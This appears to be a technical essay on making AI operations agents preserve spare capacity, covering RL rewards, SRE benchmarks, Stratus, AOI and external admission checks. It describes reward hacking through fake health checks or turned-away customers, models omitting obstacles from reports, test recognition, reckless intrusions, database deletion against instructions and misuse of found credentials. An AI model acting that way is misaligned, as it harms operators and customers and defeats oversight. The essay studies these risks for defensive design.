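Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used form of reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the training software compares each attempt's reward Rᵢ with the group's average μ and standard deviation σ:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Training then makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely.

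Suppose the shop's agent replaces a payment copy four times in a simulator, twice by removing the old copy first and twice by adding the new one first. All four attempts end with four healthy copies, so each earns a reward of 1. Since the average is also 1, every A is zero and the agent learns nothing about the order. If the reward also favors low cost, the attempts that remove first score higher because they never run a fifth copy.

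A simulator with random crashes would penalize removing the old copy first, but only rarely. At the failure rate in the earlier rollout example, one of the three remaining copies would crash during about one in 2,000 ten-minute replacements. By the 3/p rule for canaries, the agent would need about 6,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such crash. In all other attempts, removing first would earn the full reward.

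Current benchmarks already reward shortcuts of this kind. In *SREGym*, agents whose diagnosis was wrong still ended the failure 22% to 62% of the time, sometimes because a familiar remedy happened to fit the symptom. Clark and colleagues point out that on ITBench, an older benchmark, a loop that keeps restarting programs "solves" 8 of 18 repair problems because it clears the alert without fixing the defect. Training on those problems would reward an agent for restarts, which are small cases of break-before-make.

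This will matter soon because both research teams expect people to use their benchmarks for training. Clark and colleagues call a training version of *SREGym* a clear next step, and Tian and colleagues suggest their scores could serve as training rewards.

### What simulators leave out

A simulator contains only the dependencies someone thought to build. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the requirement gap, which is the difference between what people want and what they wrote down, from the model gap, which is the difference between the test environment and the real one. In the paper's example, a coding agent had to speed up a program that stores data. It achieved a sixfold gain and passed every correctness test by regenerating the test's predictable values instead of storing them. Nobody had written down that the program must store what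 customers send, and real customers send values no program can predict.

A redundancy simulator would have the same two gaps. It might have no monthly accounting job that contacts the old copy, and no test volume that turns out to hold production data, as happened at PocketOS. Its spare copies also may not be independent. In the main *SRE-Marathon* setup, for example, the two zones that are supposed to fail separately run on one machine.

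Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can prove such gaps are closed in a changing world, and suggest revising the tests whenever real use reveals a problem. For the shop, that would mean turning each outage into a training case. The agent would still miss a dependency the first time, but might not miss it again. The method is inherently slow because each lesson requires an outage or a near miss.

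### A reward for every moment of the change

The reward can instead follow the capacity condition, C(t) − m(t) ≥ D(t), from the first command to the last effect. Here is one possible version:

R = 100F − 5N − 50S − 0.1X

F is 1 if the change ends in the desired state and 0 otherwise. N is the minutes without a spare, S is the minutes when capacity is below demand, and X is the time that extra copies run, in copy-minutes. The table applies these measures to replacing one of four payment copies at peak load. In the last two rows, another copy crashes at minute 5, and the agent immediately starts a replacement for it too.

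| What happens | N | S | X | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove first, no crash | 10 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Add first, no crash | 0 | 0 | 10 | 99 |
| Remove first, crash | 15 | 5 | 0 | −225 |
| Add first, crash | 5 | 0 | 15 | 73.5 |

A reward for the final state would be 100 in every row. This reward differs by 49 points between the two orders even when nothing crashes, so the agent can learn from every attempt instead of one in 2,000.

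The penalty for lacking a spare is the main reason the agent learns to add a new copy before removing the old one. Without it, removing first would lose 250 points in about one attempt in 2,000, when a crash causes an outage, for an average loss of about 0.13 points per attempt. Adding first would lose one point every time for the extra copy. The agent would therefore learn to remove first, despite the heavy outage penalty. Making that penalty eight times larger would equalize the average losses, but the agent would still encounter an outage only about once in 2,000 attempts.

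In the last row, adding first also loses points for a crash the agent didn't cause. The comparison is fairer if every attempt in a group faces the same crash at the same minute. *SRE-Marathon* can already repeat a schedule of faults exactly.

An agent could game this reward through the health check. Suppose it creates the fifth copy with a check that always passes. The training software counts the new copy as working within seconds, and the agent removes the old one immediately. The measured values of N, S and X are all close to zero, although the shop has no spare for ten minutes. The reward is about 100, one point more than for honest work, so training would push the agent toward the trick.

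The agent could also lower D(t) by telling the load balancer to turn customers away. Measured demand would then fall, and three copies would appear to be enough. The degradation measure in *SRE-Marathon* might have a similar weakness. It weights failures by traffic at the service's entry point, so if an agent blocked customers before that point, their failed requests might not count.

The training software can prevent both tricks by sending its own test payments to each new copy and counting demand from the customers' side. But designers can only block tricks they have thought of, and training is in effect a search for others.

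### AOI: separate roles for reading and writing

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AOI*, tried both training and a division of labor. Their system splits an infrastructure agent into four roles:

- The Observer decides what to do next but can't run commands.
- The Probe runs commands that only read.
- The Executor makes changes, using only commands on an approved list, and can ask the Probe to check something first.
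- The Compressor shortens the output, and the Observer sees only this shortened version.

They tested it on AIOpsLab, a set of 86 tasks on live Kubernetes systems. Only 13 require a repair. In the others, the agent has to detect a fault, locate it or explain its cause.

The division of labor seemed to help even without training. With the same small open model, Qwen3-14B, AOI solved 38.6% of tasks on average and Stratus solved 22.1%. On the repair tasks, the averages were 23.1% and 15.4%. Yang and colleagues credit the separation of reading from writing, which makes the system gather evidence before it changes anything. But AOI and Stratus also differ in how they handle memory and long outputs, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the separation.

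For make-before-break, the split gives the Executor a natural moment to count healthy copies. The approved list alone would not enforce the rule, because it controls which commands the Executor may run, and removing a copy takes the same command whether or not the replacement is ready.

#### What training changed

Yang and colleagues then trained the Observer with GRPO on 23 tasks. For each decision, the Observer produced four candidates, and a language model scored them, mostly on the quality of the reasoning and on whether they targeted the right part of the system. The researchers tested the trained Observer on the other 63 tasks, 48 of which involved kinds of fault that weren't in the training tasks.

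| Task | Number of tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a fault | 22 | 65.5% | 90.9% |
| Locate it | 22 | 22.7% | 18.2% |
| Explain its cause | 12 | 6.7% | 16.7% |
| Repair it | 7 | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| All | 63 | 33.7% | 42.9% |

The gains in detection are evidence that a trained habit can carry over to new situations, which training agents to keep redundancy would depend on. Repairs didn't improve, but the training covered only the Observer, and the Executor writes the repair commands. The reward also depended on the text of each decision, not on what happened to the service afterwards. *AOI* therefore offers little evidence about whether training can teach an agent to make changes in a safe order.

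#### What the failed runs contributed

Yang and colleagues trained a second component, the Evolver, on 49 successful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then gave it 37 runs in which Sonnet had failed, and it wrote a corrected plan for each. The Observer received these plans as advice in its prompt. They did not train the model on the failed runs, although the paper's subtitle describes turning failed runs into training signals.

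The advice made the untrained Observer more consistent. Its average success on the 37 tasks rose from 24.9% to 29.7%, although the share it solved at least once in five attempts fell from 54% to 49%. The trained Observer barely improved, from 33.5% to 33.8%. No version solved any of the three repair tasks in the group.

Learning from failures would also miss most violations of make-before-break, because AOI sorts runs by their outcome. A run that removed the old copy first without causing a failure would count as a success and could become training material. AOI then cuts each successful run to the shortest sequence of commands that led to the right answer. That is reasonable for diagnosis, but applied to repairs it could delete the commands that created and checked a fifth copy, since the run would have succeeded without them. Training for redundancy would require sorting runs by how long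 they left the system without a spare.

### Instructions, recklessness and teams

An operator who can't retrain a model can still give it instructions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, summarizes OpenAI's safety report on two models released in November 2026. The report found that they performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles, such as a missing file that had blocked the work, out of their work reports. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

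Such an omission could be serious during a replacement. Suppose a quota stops the shop's agent from starting a fifth copy, so it removes an old one first and reports that the replacement is complete. The report is true, but nobody learns that the shop went without a spare. An instruction to list every failed or skipped step takes almost no effort to add and would probably catch many such cases. It would not catch all of them, because agents can ignore instructions, as Replit's agent did when it deleted a database after being told to change nothing.

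The same release shows that a good habit can weaken from one model to the next. Tests before each upgrade can catch this, but they may become less reliable. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than its predecessor did. A model that recognizes a simulator could keep a spare there but not in production.

Mistaking the real world for a test can be dangerous too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt to hide what they had done.

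An agent that keeps a spare only in production has to recognize when it is in production, and these cases suggest that it may not. Training agents to keep a spare in every environment would be safer. This would add a few copies to test systems, where they are usually small and cheap.

Adding agents doesn't necessarily help. In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan and colleagues studied why teams of agents can act less safely than one agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, with agents in teams checking less and more often ignoring or deflecting problems. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead and having a coordinator publish a safety specification did.

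If one agent plans a change and another executes it, the planner could easily assume that the executor will count the copies, while the executor assumes that the plan already allows for them. The operator can explicitly assign the count to one of them, probably the executor, because it acts last and its count will be the most recent.

### Whether to put agents on call

Engineers take turns being on call, which means responding to alerts at any hour. *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (Tane, 2026) argues that agents should respond first and call a person only when they meet something new. Tane writes that companies set their alert thresholds high to avoid waking engineers, so they ignore weak signals such as a 3% slowdown. An agent could check thousands of these. It could also examine each change before release, for example to check whether the order of deployment matters. Tane is building a product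 for this, so he has a stake in the argument.

Large companies are moving toward using AI agents for on-call work. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an agent that responds first when the company's software builds and tests fail, and uses written criteria to decide whether to page an engineer. Google's *AI in SRE* describes developing autonomous agents for complex on-call work.

Lorin Hochstein (2026), who writes about software failures, replied to Tane a day later in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. He accepts that agents will fix many incidents but worries about the one that is too complex for them. He predicts that the agents will not call anyone, but will try a repair that makes things worse, then try others, and that people will join only after several failures. Those people will then have to understand the original fault and everything the agents changed, perhaps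 while the agents are still changing things. He also expects better models to be harder to predict, because their behavior will become more complex without becoming more human.

The two writers disagree mainly about whether an agent will recognize an incident it can't handle. *SREGym* offers some support for Hochstein. Without the added disturbances, Stratus with Sonnet made an average of 3.8 repair attempts when its diagnosis was wrong and 1.9 when it was right, so it changed the system more when it misunderstood the problem. But the repeated attempts often worked, and Stratus still ended 61.5% of the failures it had misdiagnosed.

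The agents in *SRE-Marathon* mostly failed in the opposite way, by doing too little. As faults piled up, ReAct with Kimi K2.5 went from about 4 incident reports a turn to more than 35 but took little additional action. In the last ten minutes, only two of the methods using that model still averaged at least one attempted change per turn. With such an agent, customers would suffer from unrepaired faults, and engineers would find many reports but few new changes to untangle. Stronger models may act more, which could lead to better repairs or to the incident that Hochstein describes.

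Tane's proposal is also more cautious than its title suggests. He wants most investigations to end in a proposed code change that a person approves or rejects, and he advises teams to begin with a read-only agent. Hochstein's scenario requires agents that can change live systems without asking. Tane also allows this when an automatic fix exists, and that part of his proposal needs the most evidence.

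Make-before-break would limit the damage in Hochstein's scenario. Suppose the shop's agent decides at peak load that a healthy payment copy is faulty, and each replacement it creates fails to start. If the agent removes a copy before starting its replacement and moves on to another copy after each failure, two failed attempts leave the shop with two copies, and a third of payments fail. If it waits for each replacement to work before removing the original, all four original copies are still taking payments when the engineers arrive, alongside a few broken replacements.

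## Enforcing the rule outside the agent

A make-before-break rule that the agent must apply itself protects the system only if the agent follows it even when it has misunderstood the incident. An admission check is a test that runs outside the agent and that a proposed change must pass before it takes effect. If the check blocks the removal of a copy of the payment service until four other copies are working, it works whether the agent is confused, careless, or obeying text that an attacker planted in a log.

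Even an agent that usually follows the rule can break it regularly if it makes enough changes. The shop's 50 daily rollouts involve 200 removals, so an agent that used the right order 99% of the time would get about two a day wrong. A check on each removal could stop both without anyone first having to work out why the agent made the mistake.

This works only if the agent can neither alter the check nor reach the system by another route. Bilal and colleagues therefore define each level of autonomy by the tools an agent may use and the gates it can't bypass. Operators already have several such gates, although engineers designed most of them to guard against human mistakes.

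### Credentials and deletion locks

The control plane checks a program's credential, such as an access token, to determine which requests the program may make. A token that could only manage web domains would have stopped the PocketOS agent from deleting the volume, whatever assumptions it made about the volume.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes a design for agents on Kubernetes that divides access by task. In its example, one agent with read-only access summarizes the logs when errors rise in a checkout service, and another proposes a restart. A gateway holds the request until an on-call engineer approves that exact command, then forwards it with a different token. The Kubernetes API server, which receives every request to the control plane, checks the permissions again.

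But credentials, like AOI's approved command list, don't enforce the order of actions. The shop's agent needs permission to remove payment copies, and that permission is valid whether or not the replacement is ready.

While a resource has a deletion lock, the cloud platform blocks any attempt to delete it, even by someone who otherwise has permission. A lock on the DataTalks.Club database would probably have kept it in place while Terraform deleted the network around it.

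A deletion lock doesn't stop an agent from emptying every table in a database or disconnecting the database from the service. Locks also get in the way of ordinary replacements, which end with a deletion. An agent that removes locks 50 times a day to finish its work will probably remove one from the wrong resource eventually. Locks are better suited to resources that should rarely be deleted, such as databases and backups, and only a person should be able to remove those locks.

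### Terraform's lifecycle settings

When Terraform can't update a resource in place, by default it destroys the resource and then creates a new one, according to the *lifecycle reference* from HashiCorp, Terraform's maker. An agent that edits one line of a configuration can therefore cause break-before-make without writing a delete command.

The `create_before_destroy` setting reverses the order. It isn't the default because many cloud resources need a unique name, so the old and new ones can't always exist together. The setting covers only the first and last of the four steps in make-before-break. Terraform doesn't send the new server a test payment or wait for customers to move across, so a faulty server can still replace a good one.

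Another setting, `prevent_destroy`, makes Terraform reject any plan that would destroy the resource. But the setting is part of the resource's own description, and HashiCorp warns that if someone removes that description, Terraform destroys the resource even if `prevent_destroy` was on. If an agent tidying up a configuration deleted a database's description because it considered it unused, the protection would go with it and Terraform would destroy the database.

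Both settings accept only fixed values, so neither can depend on current load or the number of healthy copies. They also have no effect if the agent sends a delete command straight to the cloud provider.

### Kubernetes disruption budgets

A disruption budget limits evictions based on how many copies are available. Suppose the shop requires at least four available payment copies, and the agent sends eviction requests to empty a machine for repair. With four copies running, Kubernetes blocks the eviction of any of them. Once a fifth passes its health check, Kubernetes allows one to be evicted. The budget therefore enforces make-before-break for evictions.

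Kubernetes' documentation warns that deleting a copy directly, or deleting the description that controls all the copies, bypasses the budget. Gremlin's *Managing Kubernetes node drains with Pod Disruption Budgets* explains that the budget doesn't limit rolling updates either, although the copies they take down count against it. A rolling update with the default settings could still take one of the shop's four copies out of service before its replacement is ready. The Kubernetes documentation also advises service owners to confirm that their cluster's operator respects the budgets at all.

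An operator can close part of this gap by letting the agent evict copies but not delete them or edit the budget. The budget still doesn't adjust to load. A minimum of four copies blocks harmless removals at 4 a.m. and is too low on a sale day, when the shop needs five.

### Checks against live capacity

An admission check can compare a change with the current load. Kubernetes is a convenient place for one because its API server can pass each proposed change to an outside program before accepting it. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) uses this arrangement as a model for controlling agents in general. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), the outside program checks for signed approvals from a group of validators. If they are missing or invalid, the agent receives an error and the system stays unchanged. A capacity check could work the same way, counting copies instead of signatures.

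The check would have to examine more than delete commands, because the shop's agent can also remove a copy by lowering the desired number of copies from five to four. A controller then chooses a copy and stops it, so the agent never issues a delete command.

*ARBITER* (Habibi and Leon-Garcia, 2026) tries a related design on a live test cluster of four machines running a sample social network. A planner, either a set of fixed rules or a language model, proposes one of four actions, each with a size limit. Ordinary software then checks the quotas, the disruption budget and the number of other changes under way.

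In one experiment, the researchers placed a heavy workload beside a web server, where the two competed for the same processor. In all five runs, ARBITER evicted the crowded copy of the server only after a spare copy was ready and the budget allowed a disruption. This is direct evidence that outside software can enforce make-before-break on a running cluster. It provides little evidence about language models, because fixed rules proposed the moves and test software approved them automatically.

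A check can enforce a safe order for a change that isn't worth making. The evictions didn't improve the service. The cluster handled about 561 requests a second with ARBITER's repair and 620 with Kubernetes' usual automatic scaling alone.

### How Stratus undoes its own repairs

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, took a different approach, which is to let an agent try a repair and reverse it if the system ends up worse. They presented the work at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Stratus has four agents:

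- The detection agent finds the failure.
- The diagnosis agent looks for its location and cause.
- The mitigation agent plans a repair and carries it out.
- The undo agent reverses a repair that didn't work.

A fixed program, not a language model, decides which agent runs next. The first two agents can only read. Software around all four agents blocks certain commands, including any that would delete a whole group of resources or open an interactive session. Without these rules, 10.5% of the commands issued with GPT-4o would have made the system hang.

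Before each change, Stratus saves the current state of the affected object on a stack. To undo a repair, it works back through the stack from the latest change to the first. It rejects actions it cannot undo, or converts them into ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

#### The formal property

Chen and colleagues call their safety property Transactional No-Regression. It starts with a measure of severity, μ, for any state s of the system:

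μ(s) = w₁|A| + w₂|V| + w₃|L|

|A| is the number of active alerts, |V| the number of broken service targets and |L| the number of unhealthy machines. The operator chooses the positive weights w. If the whole system is down, μ is infinite.

A repair is a transaction, meaning a sequence of k commands that takes the system from a state s_pre to a state s_post. Stratus keeps the repair if the system hasn't crashed and

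μ(s_post) ≤ μ(s_pre)

Otherwise it undoes every command in the sequence. The property rests on three assumptions:

- **One writer.** Only one agent at a time can change the system.
- **Faithful undo.** Undoing a failed repair restores s_pre exactly.
- **Bounded length.** No transaction has more than K commands. Chen and colleagues set K to 20.

If the severity is b when Stratus first detects the failure, the property guarantees that μ(s) ≤ b in every state s before or after a transaction. The proof is that each step preserves this limit, because reading changes nothing, a repair that Stratus keeps can't raise the severity, and a repair that it undoes returns the system to a state that already met the limit.

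The proof assumes that only the agents can change the system. In the shop, memory can keep filling up while the diagnosis agent reads the logs, and the severity then rises without any command. Faithful undo is also hard. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that application data and effects outside the system may need separate compensating actions.

#### Results with and without undo

Chen and colleagues tested Stratus on the repair problems in two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench. The table gives the share of problems solved when every agent used GPT-4o.

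| Agent | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier agent | 46.2% | 9.2% |
| Stratus | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| Stratus with retries but no undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| Stratus with a single attempt | 15.4% | 11.1% |

Stratus solved 1.5 times as many problems as the best earlier agent on AIOpsLab and 5.4 times as many on ITBench. Chen and colleagues also report an advantage of at least 1.5 times with two other models. But Stratus took about 14 minutes and cost $0.88 per AIOpsLab problem, compared with four minutes and $0.21 for the best earlier agent.

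Without undo, Stratus solved three AIOpsLab problems instead of nine, because each new attempt had to start from the state the last one left behind. On ITBench, undo made no difference to the success rate, mainly because restarts alone clear the alerts in eight of its problems.

The samples are small, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. A stronger model would need undo less if it succeeded more often on the first attempt. The tests measured success, time, steps and cost, but not how many requests failed during Stratus's attempts. That number could be large, since Stratus retried at least once on more than 80% of the AIOpsLab problems and at least five times on more than 30%.

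#### Harm during a repair

Transactional No-Regression compares the states before and after a repair but sets no limit on the states in between, as three of Chen and colleagues' examples show.

| Repair | Severity before, during and after | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Empty a machine and move its work elsewhere | 12 → 18 → 9 | Kept |
| Stop every copy, change the release, start three copies | 15 → 22 → 11 | Kept |
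| The same, with a faulty release | 15 → 24 → 30 | Undone, back to 15 |

The second repair is break-before-make, although the paper calls it a rolling upgrade. If the shop's agent did the same at peak load and the new copies took two minutes to start, 108,000 payment requests would fail. Stratus would still keep the repair, because the severity would end lower than it began. Customers would notice the middle states, which Chen and colleagues describe as hidden, because they are hidden only from the other agents.

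The severity measure can also miss the loss of a spare copy. If the agent deletes one of four healthy copies of the payment service, no alert fires, no target is breached and no machine becomes unhealthy. Severity is zero before and after, so Stratus keeps the change. The operator would need to add an alert for missing copies.

Transactional No-Regression therefore protects less against harm during a change than make-before-break, which requires enough capacity at every moment. Balasubramanian likewise treats Transactional No-Regression as a form of rollback. But make-before-break doesn't cover every failure that Transactional No-Regression does. A new release can replace the old one without any loss of capacity and then start rejecting refunds. The capacity condition would still be met, but Stratus would reverse the change if the failures raised an alert.

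Setting K to 1 would make Stratus compare severities after every command. Any harm would end sooner, but Stratus would also undo the first step of some good repairs, which make things worse before they make them better. Only a check that runs before the command can prevent the gap left by a lost spare, because a later comparison would find the copy already missing, and the shop would need ten minutes to start another.

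### Permission that depends on fresh evidence

The facts that justified an approval may no longer be true when the agent makes the change. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a system that ties each permission to the evidence behind it and rechecks that evidence just before the change.

The agent holds no credentials and can only propose changes. Suppose it proposes removing payment copy A. Software turns the request into a structured description of the target, the conditions that must hold and how to reverse the change. It then collects evidence, such as the list of working copies, and computes a digest, a short code that would change if anyone altered the evidence.

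Next, the system scores the possible consequences, including how much the change could affect and how hard it would be to reverse. The score determines what approval the change needs. A simple restart needs only an automatic policy check, a rollback needs approval from a group of automated validators, and a firewall change also needs human approval. Agents may not delete audit logs at all.

If the request passes, the system issues a signed certificate that covers only this change and expires after a set time. A separate program called the broker holds the credentials. Before making the change, the broker verifies the certificate and compares the live system with the recorded evidence. If the evidence listed five working copies and one has since crashed, the broker can refuse.

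He and Yu have tested this only as a prototype on one workstation, with software that imitated Kubernetes and the cloud platforms. Three engineers labeled 500 proposed changes as safe or unsafe, and the researchers ran the whole set five times. The broker's own check of the certificate took about 0.15 milliseconds, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. The unsafe admission rate was 0.4%. If that rate applied to the shop's 100 daily changes, an unsafe one would get through every two or three days.

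The broker checks the evidence immediately before the change but not in the same step, so two brokers could each count five working copies and each remove one.

### An admission check for removing a server

The following check applies the redundancy condition, C(t) − m(t) ≥ D(t), to a proposed removal and handles two requests that arrive together. In this example, each server runs one copy of the payment service.

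```
may_remove(server, service):
    lock(service)

    ready    = servers that pass a test payment now
    staying  = ready, minus those in leaving, minus server
    capacity = total capacity of staying
    largest  = capacity of the largest server in staying (0 if none)
    load     = highest load expected in the next 15 minutes

    if any measurement is over 10 seconds old:
        answer = "refuse: old data"
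    else if capacity - largest < load:
        answer = "refuse: no spare would remain"
    else:
        add server to leaving
        answer = "allow"

    unlock(service)
    return answer
```

The checker keeps a list, called `leaving`, of servers it has already approved for removal. The lock makes the checker handle requests for the same service one at a time. The table shows the results at the shop's peak load of 900 requests a second, with servers that can each handle 300.

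| Request | Ready | Already leaving | Staying | Capacity minus largest | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove A after its replacement, E, is working | A, B, C, D, E | None | 4 | 900 | Allow |
| Remove A while E is still starting | A, B, C, D | None | 3 | 600 | Refuse |
| Two agents at once: the first asks to remove A | A, B, C, D, E | None | 4 | 900 | Allow |
| The second asks to remove B | A, B, C, D, E | A | 3 | 600 | Refuse |

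In the last two rows, each request would be safe alone. Without the lock and the list, the checker could allow both, leaving the shop with three servers and no spare. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) gives a similar example, in which two agents have separate approvals to take different machines out of a three-machine service that needs two. KedgeFlow ensures that an agent can use each approval only once and only for the exact action it covers, but that doesn't help here because both approvals are valid. The paper concludes that the system would need shared reservations, which it doesn't yet have. The list in the pseudocode is a simple way to keep such reservations.

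Another option is a single lock for everything. *SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses one to stop agents from changing shared resources at the same time, along with rules about which agent goes first. Its 25 test scenarios involved two to five agents but no live infrastructure. For the shop, one lock per service would cause less waiting, provided that the services don't share spare machines.

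A server should stay on the list until the checker confirms that it is gone. If the reply to a removal command is lost, the removal may still happen, so freeing the reservation after a timeout could let a second removal through. KedgeFlow similarly treats an approval as used even when the outcome is unknown.

The check is too strict when one of four servers has crashed at peak load. It blocks removal of the crashed server, even though removing it would not reduce capacity. The operator could add an exception for servers that fail the test payment, but it should apply only to servers that store no data of their own, because a server that can't take payments may still hold data.

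### Rules that nobody wrote down

The pseudocode doesn't cover the accounting job that contacts server A once a month, so it would allow the removal, and the job would fail two weeks later. Any written check can miss a dependency like this, which is the main argument for training agents as well.

One safeguard is to refuse any action the rules don't mention. ARBITER accepts only four kinds of action, so its designers didn't have to foresee every dangerous command. It rejected all 11 bad requests that Habibi and Leon-Garcia prepared, including one to delete a whole group of resources and one for 99 extra copies. When the operator discovers a new dependency, they can add one rule that covers every agent, with no retraining.

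Enforcing the rule outside the agent doesn't help when a permitted action has an unexpected effect. He and Yu deliberately gave KedgeFlow a policy that was too permissive, and it carried out a harmful removal with a valid approval. An agent that has read about the accounting job could notice a problem that the checker can't detect, so it should be able to withdraw or delay a change that the checker would allow.

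### Old or wrong measurements

A check may rely on a number that is no longer true. The pseudocode rejects data more than ten seconds old, but another server can still crash after the check and before the removal. He and Yu distinguish three levels of protection. At the strongest level, the target system tests the condition and makes the change in one indivisible step. At the next, software tests the condition shortly before the change, as the pseudocode does. At the weakest, software only observes the result.

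The spare limits the harm from a short gap. If B crashes just after the checker allows the removal of A, the shop has no spare left, but C, D and E can still carry the full load. For a database with only one copy, the same gap could be disastrous, so the best level is worth the extra engineering there.

Fresh data can be wrong too. If the monitoring breaks and predicts no load, the pseudocode will approve removing every server, one after another. The checker can guard against this by using a second source, such as the load at the same hour last week, and taking the higher figure. If last week's load was 900, it will keep four servers. If traffic really has fallen, the only harm is a few idle servers. But last week's load won't reflect a sale this week that will double the load in an hour, so someone has to enter such events into the checker.

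### Approval fatigue

People can catch problems that neither the agent nor the checker recognizes, but only if they read the approval requests. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) replayed 1,209 recorded runs in which agents did harmless work. One set of safety rules would have required approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times a run. The runs were benchmark tasks, not infrastructure changes, but at the same rate the shop's 100 daily changes would produce about 157 requests, which would take more than five hours to review at two minutes each. If one request in 100 were faulty, a person who approved everything without reading would be right 99% of the time.

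Most requests therefore shouldn't reach a person. In the simulated workload for *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, sending people only the more consequential changes, rather than all of them, cut approvals by 68.2%. The same reduction would leave the shop with about 32 approvals a day. He and Yu also want approvers to see the exact change and the evidence for it instead of a long transcript of the agent's reasoning.

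However, someone has to decide which changes are consequential, and the prototype's automatic choice matched the engineers' in only 96.8% of cases. Approvers can also be careless at 3 a.m., even when a request is short and clear, which He and Yu list among the remaining risks. The operator could measure this risk by occasionally sending approvers a faulty request that the system would never carry out. If they approve three out of ten such requests, the operator shouldn't count on them as a safeguard. When a check is numerical, such as whether a spare would remain, the program should be able to block the change even after a person approves it.

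### When the checker fails

Using one checker for every service creates a shared cause of failure, which raises β in the beta-factor model. A wrong rule could allow bad removals across the whole company, just as CrowdStrike's automatic checker allowed a bad file. An attacker who took over the checker or its signing keys could approve any change. If the checker stops working, the operator must choose between blocking every change, including repairs, and letting every change through unchecked.

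The choice can differ by type of change. While the checker is down, the control plane can refuse removals but still let agents add copies, up to a fixed limit. The running copies keep serving customers while an agent can prepare replacements. The checker can also be much simpler than the agent, which makes it easier to test. The operator can run a new version of the checker's rules beside the old one and permit a removal only if both versions allow it.

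Sometimes the urgent repair is to remove something, such as a copy that is damaging orders. People then need a way to bypass the checker, under the same narrow terms as an emergency exception for a patch. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* advises companies to keep manual instructions somewhere that doesn't depend on the agents' own systems, with offline copies, and to practice the full procedure twice a year. Nobody can read instructions on a website that the failed system runs.

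The manual route can also be used to bypass every check, so its emergency credentials must be stored where the agent can't read them. The PocketOS agent found its token in an unrelated file, which suggests that telling an agent not to use these credentials would be poor protection.
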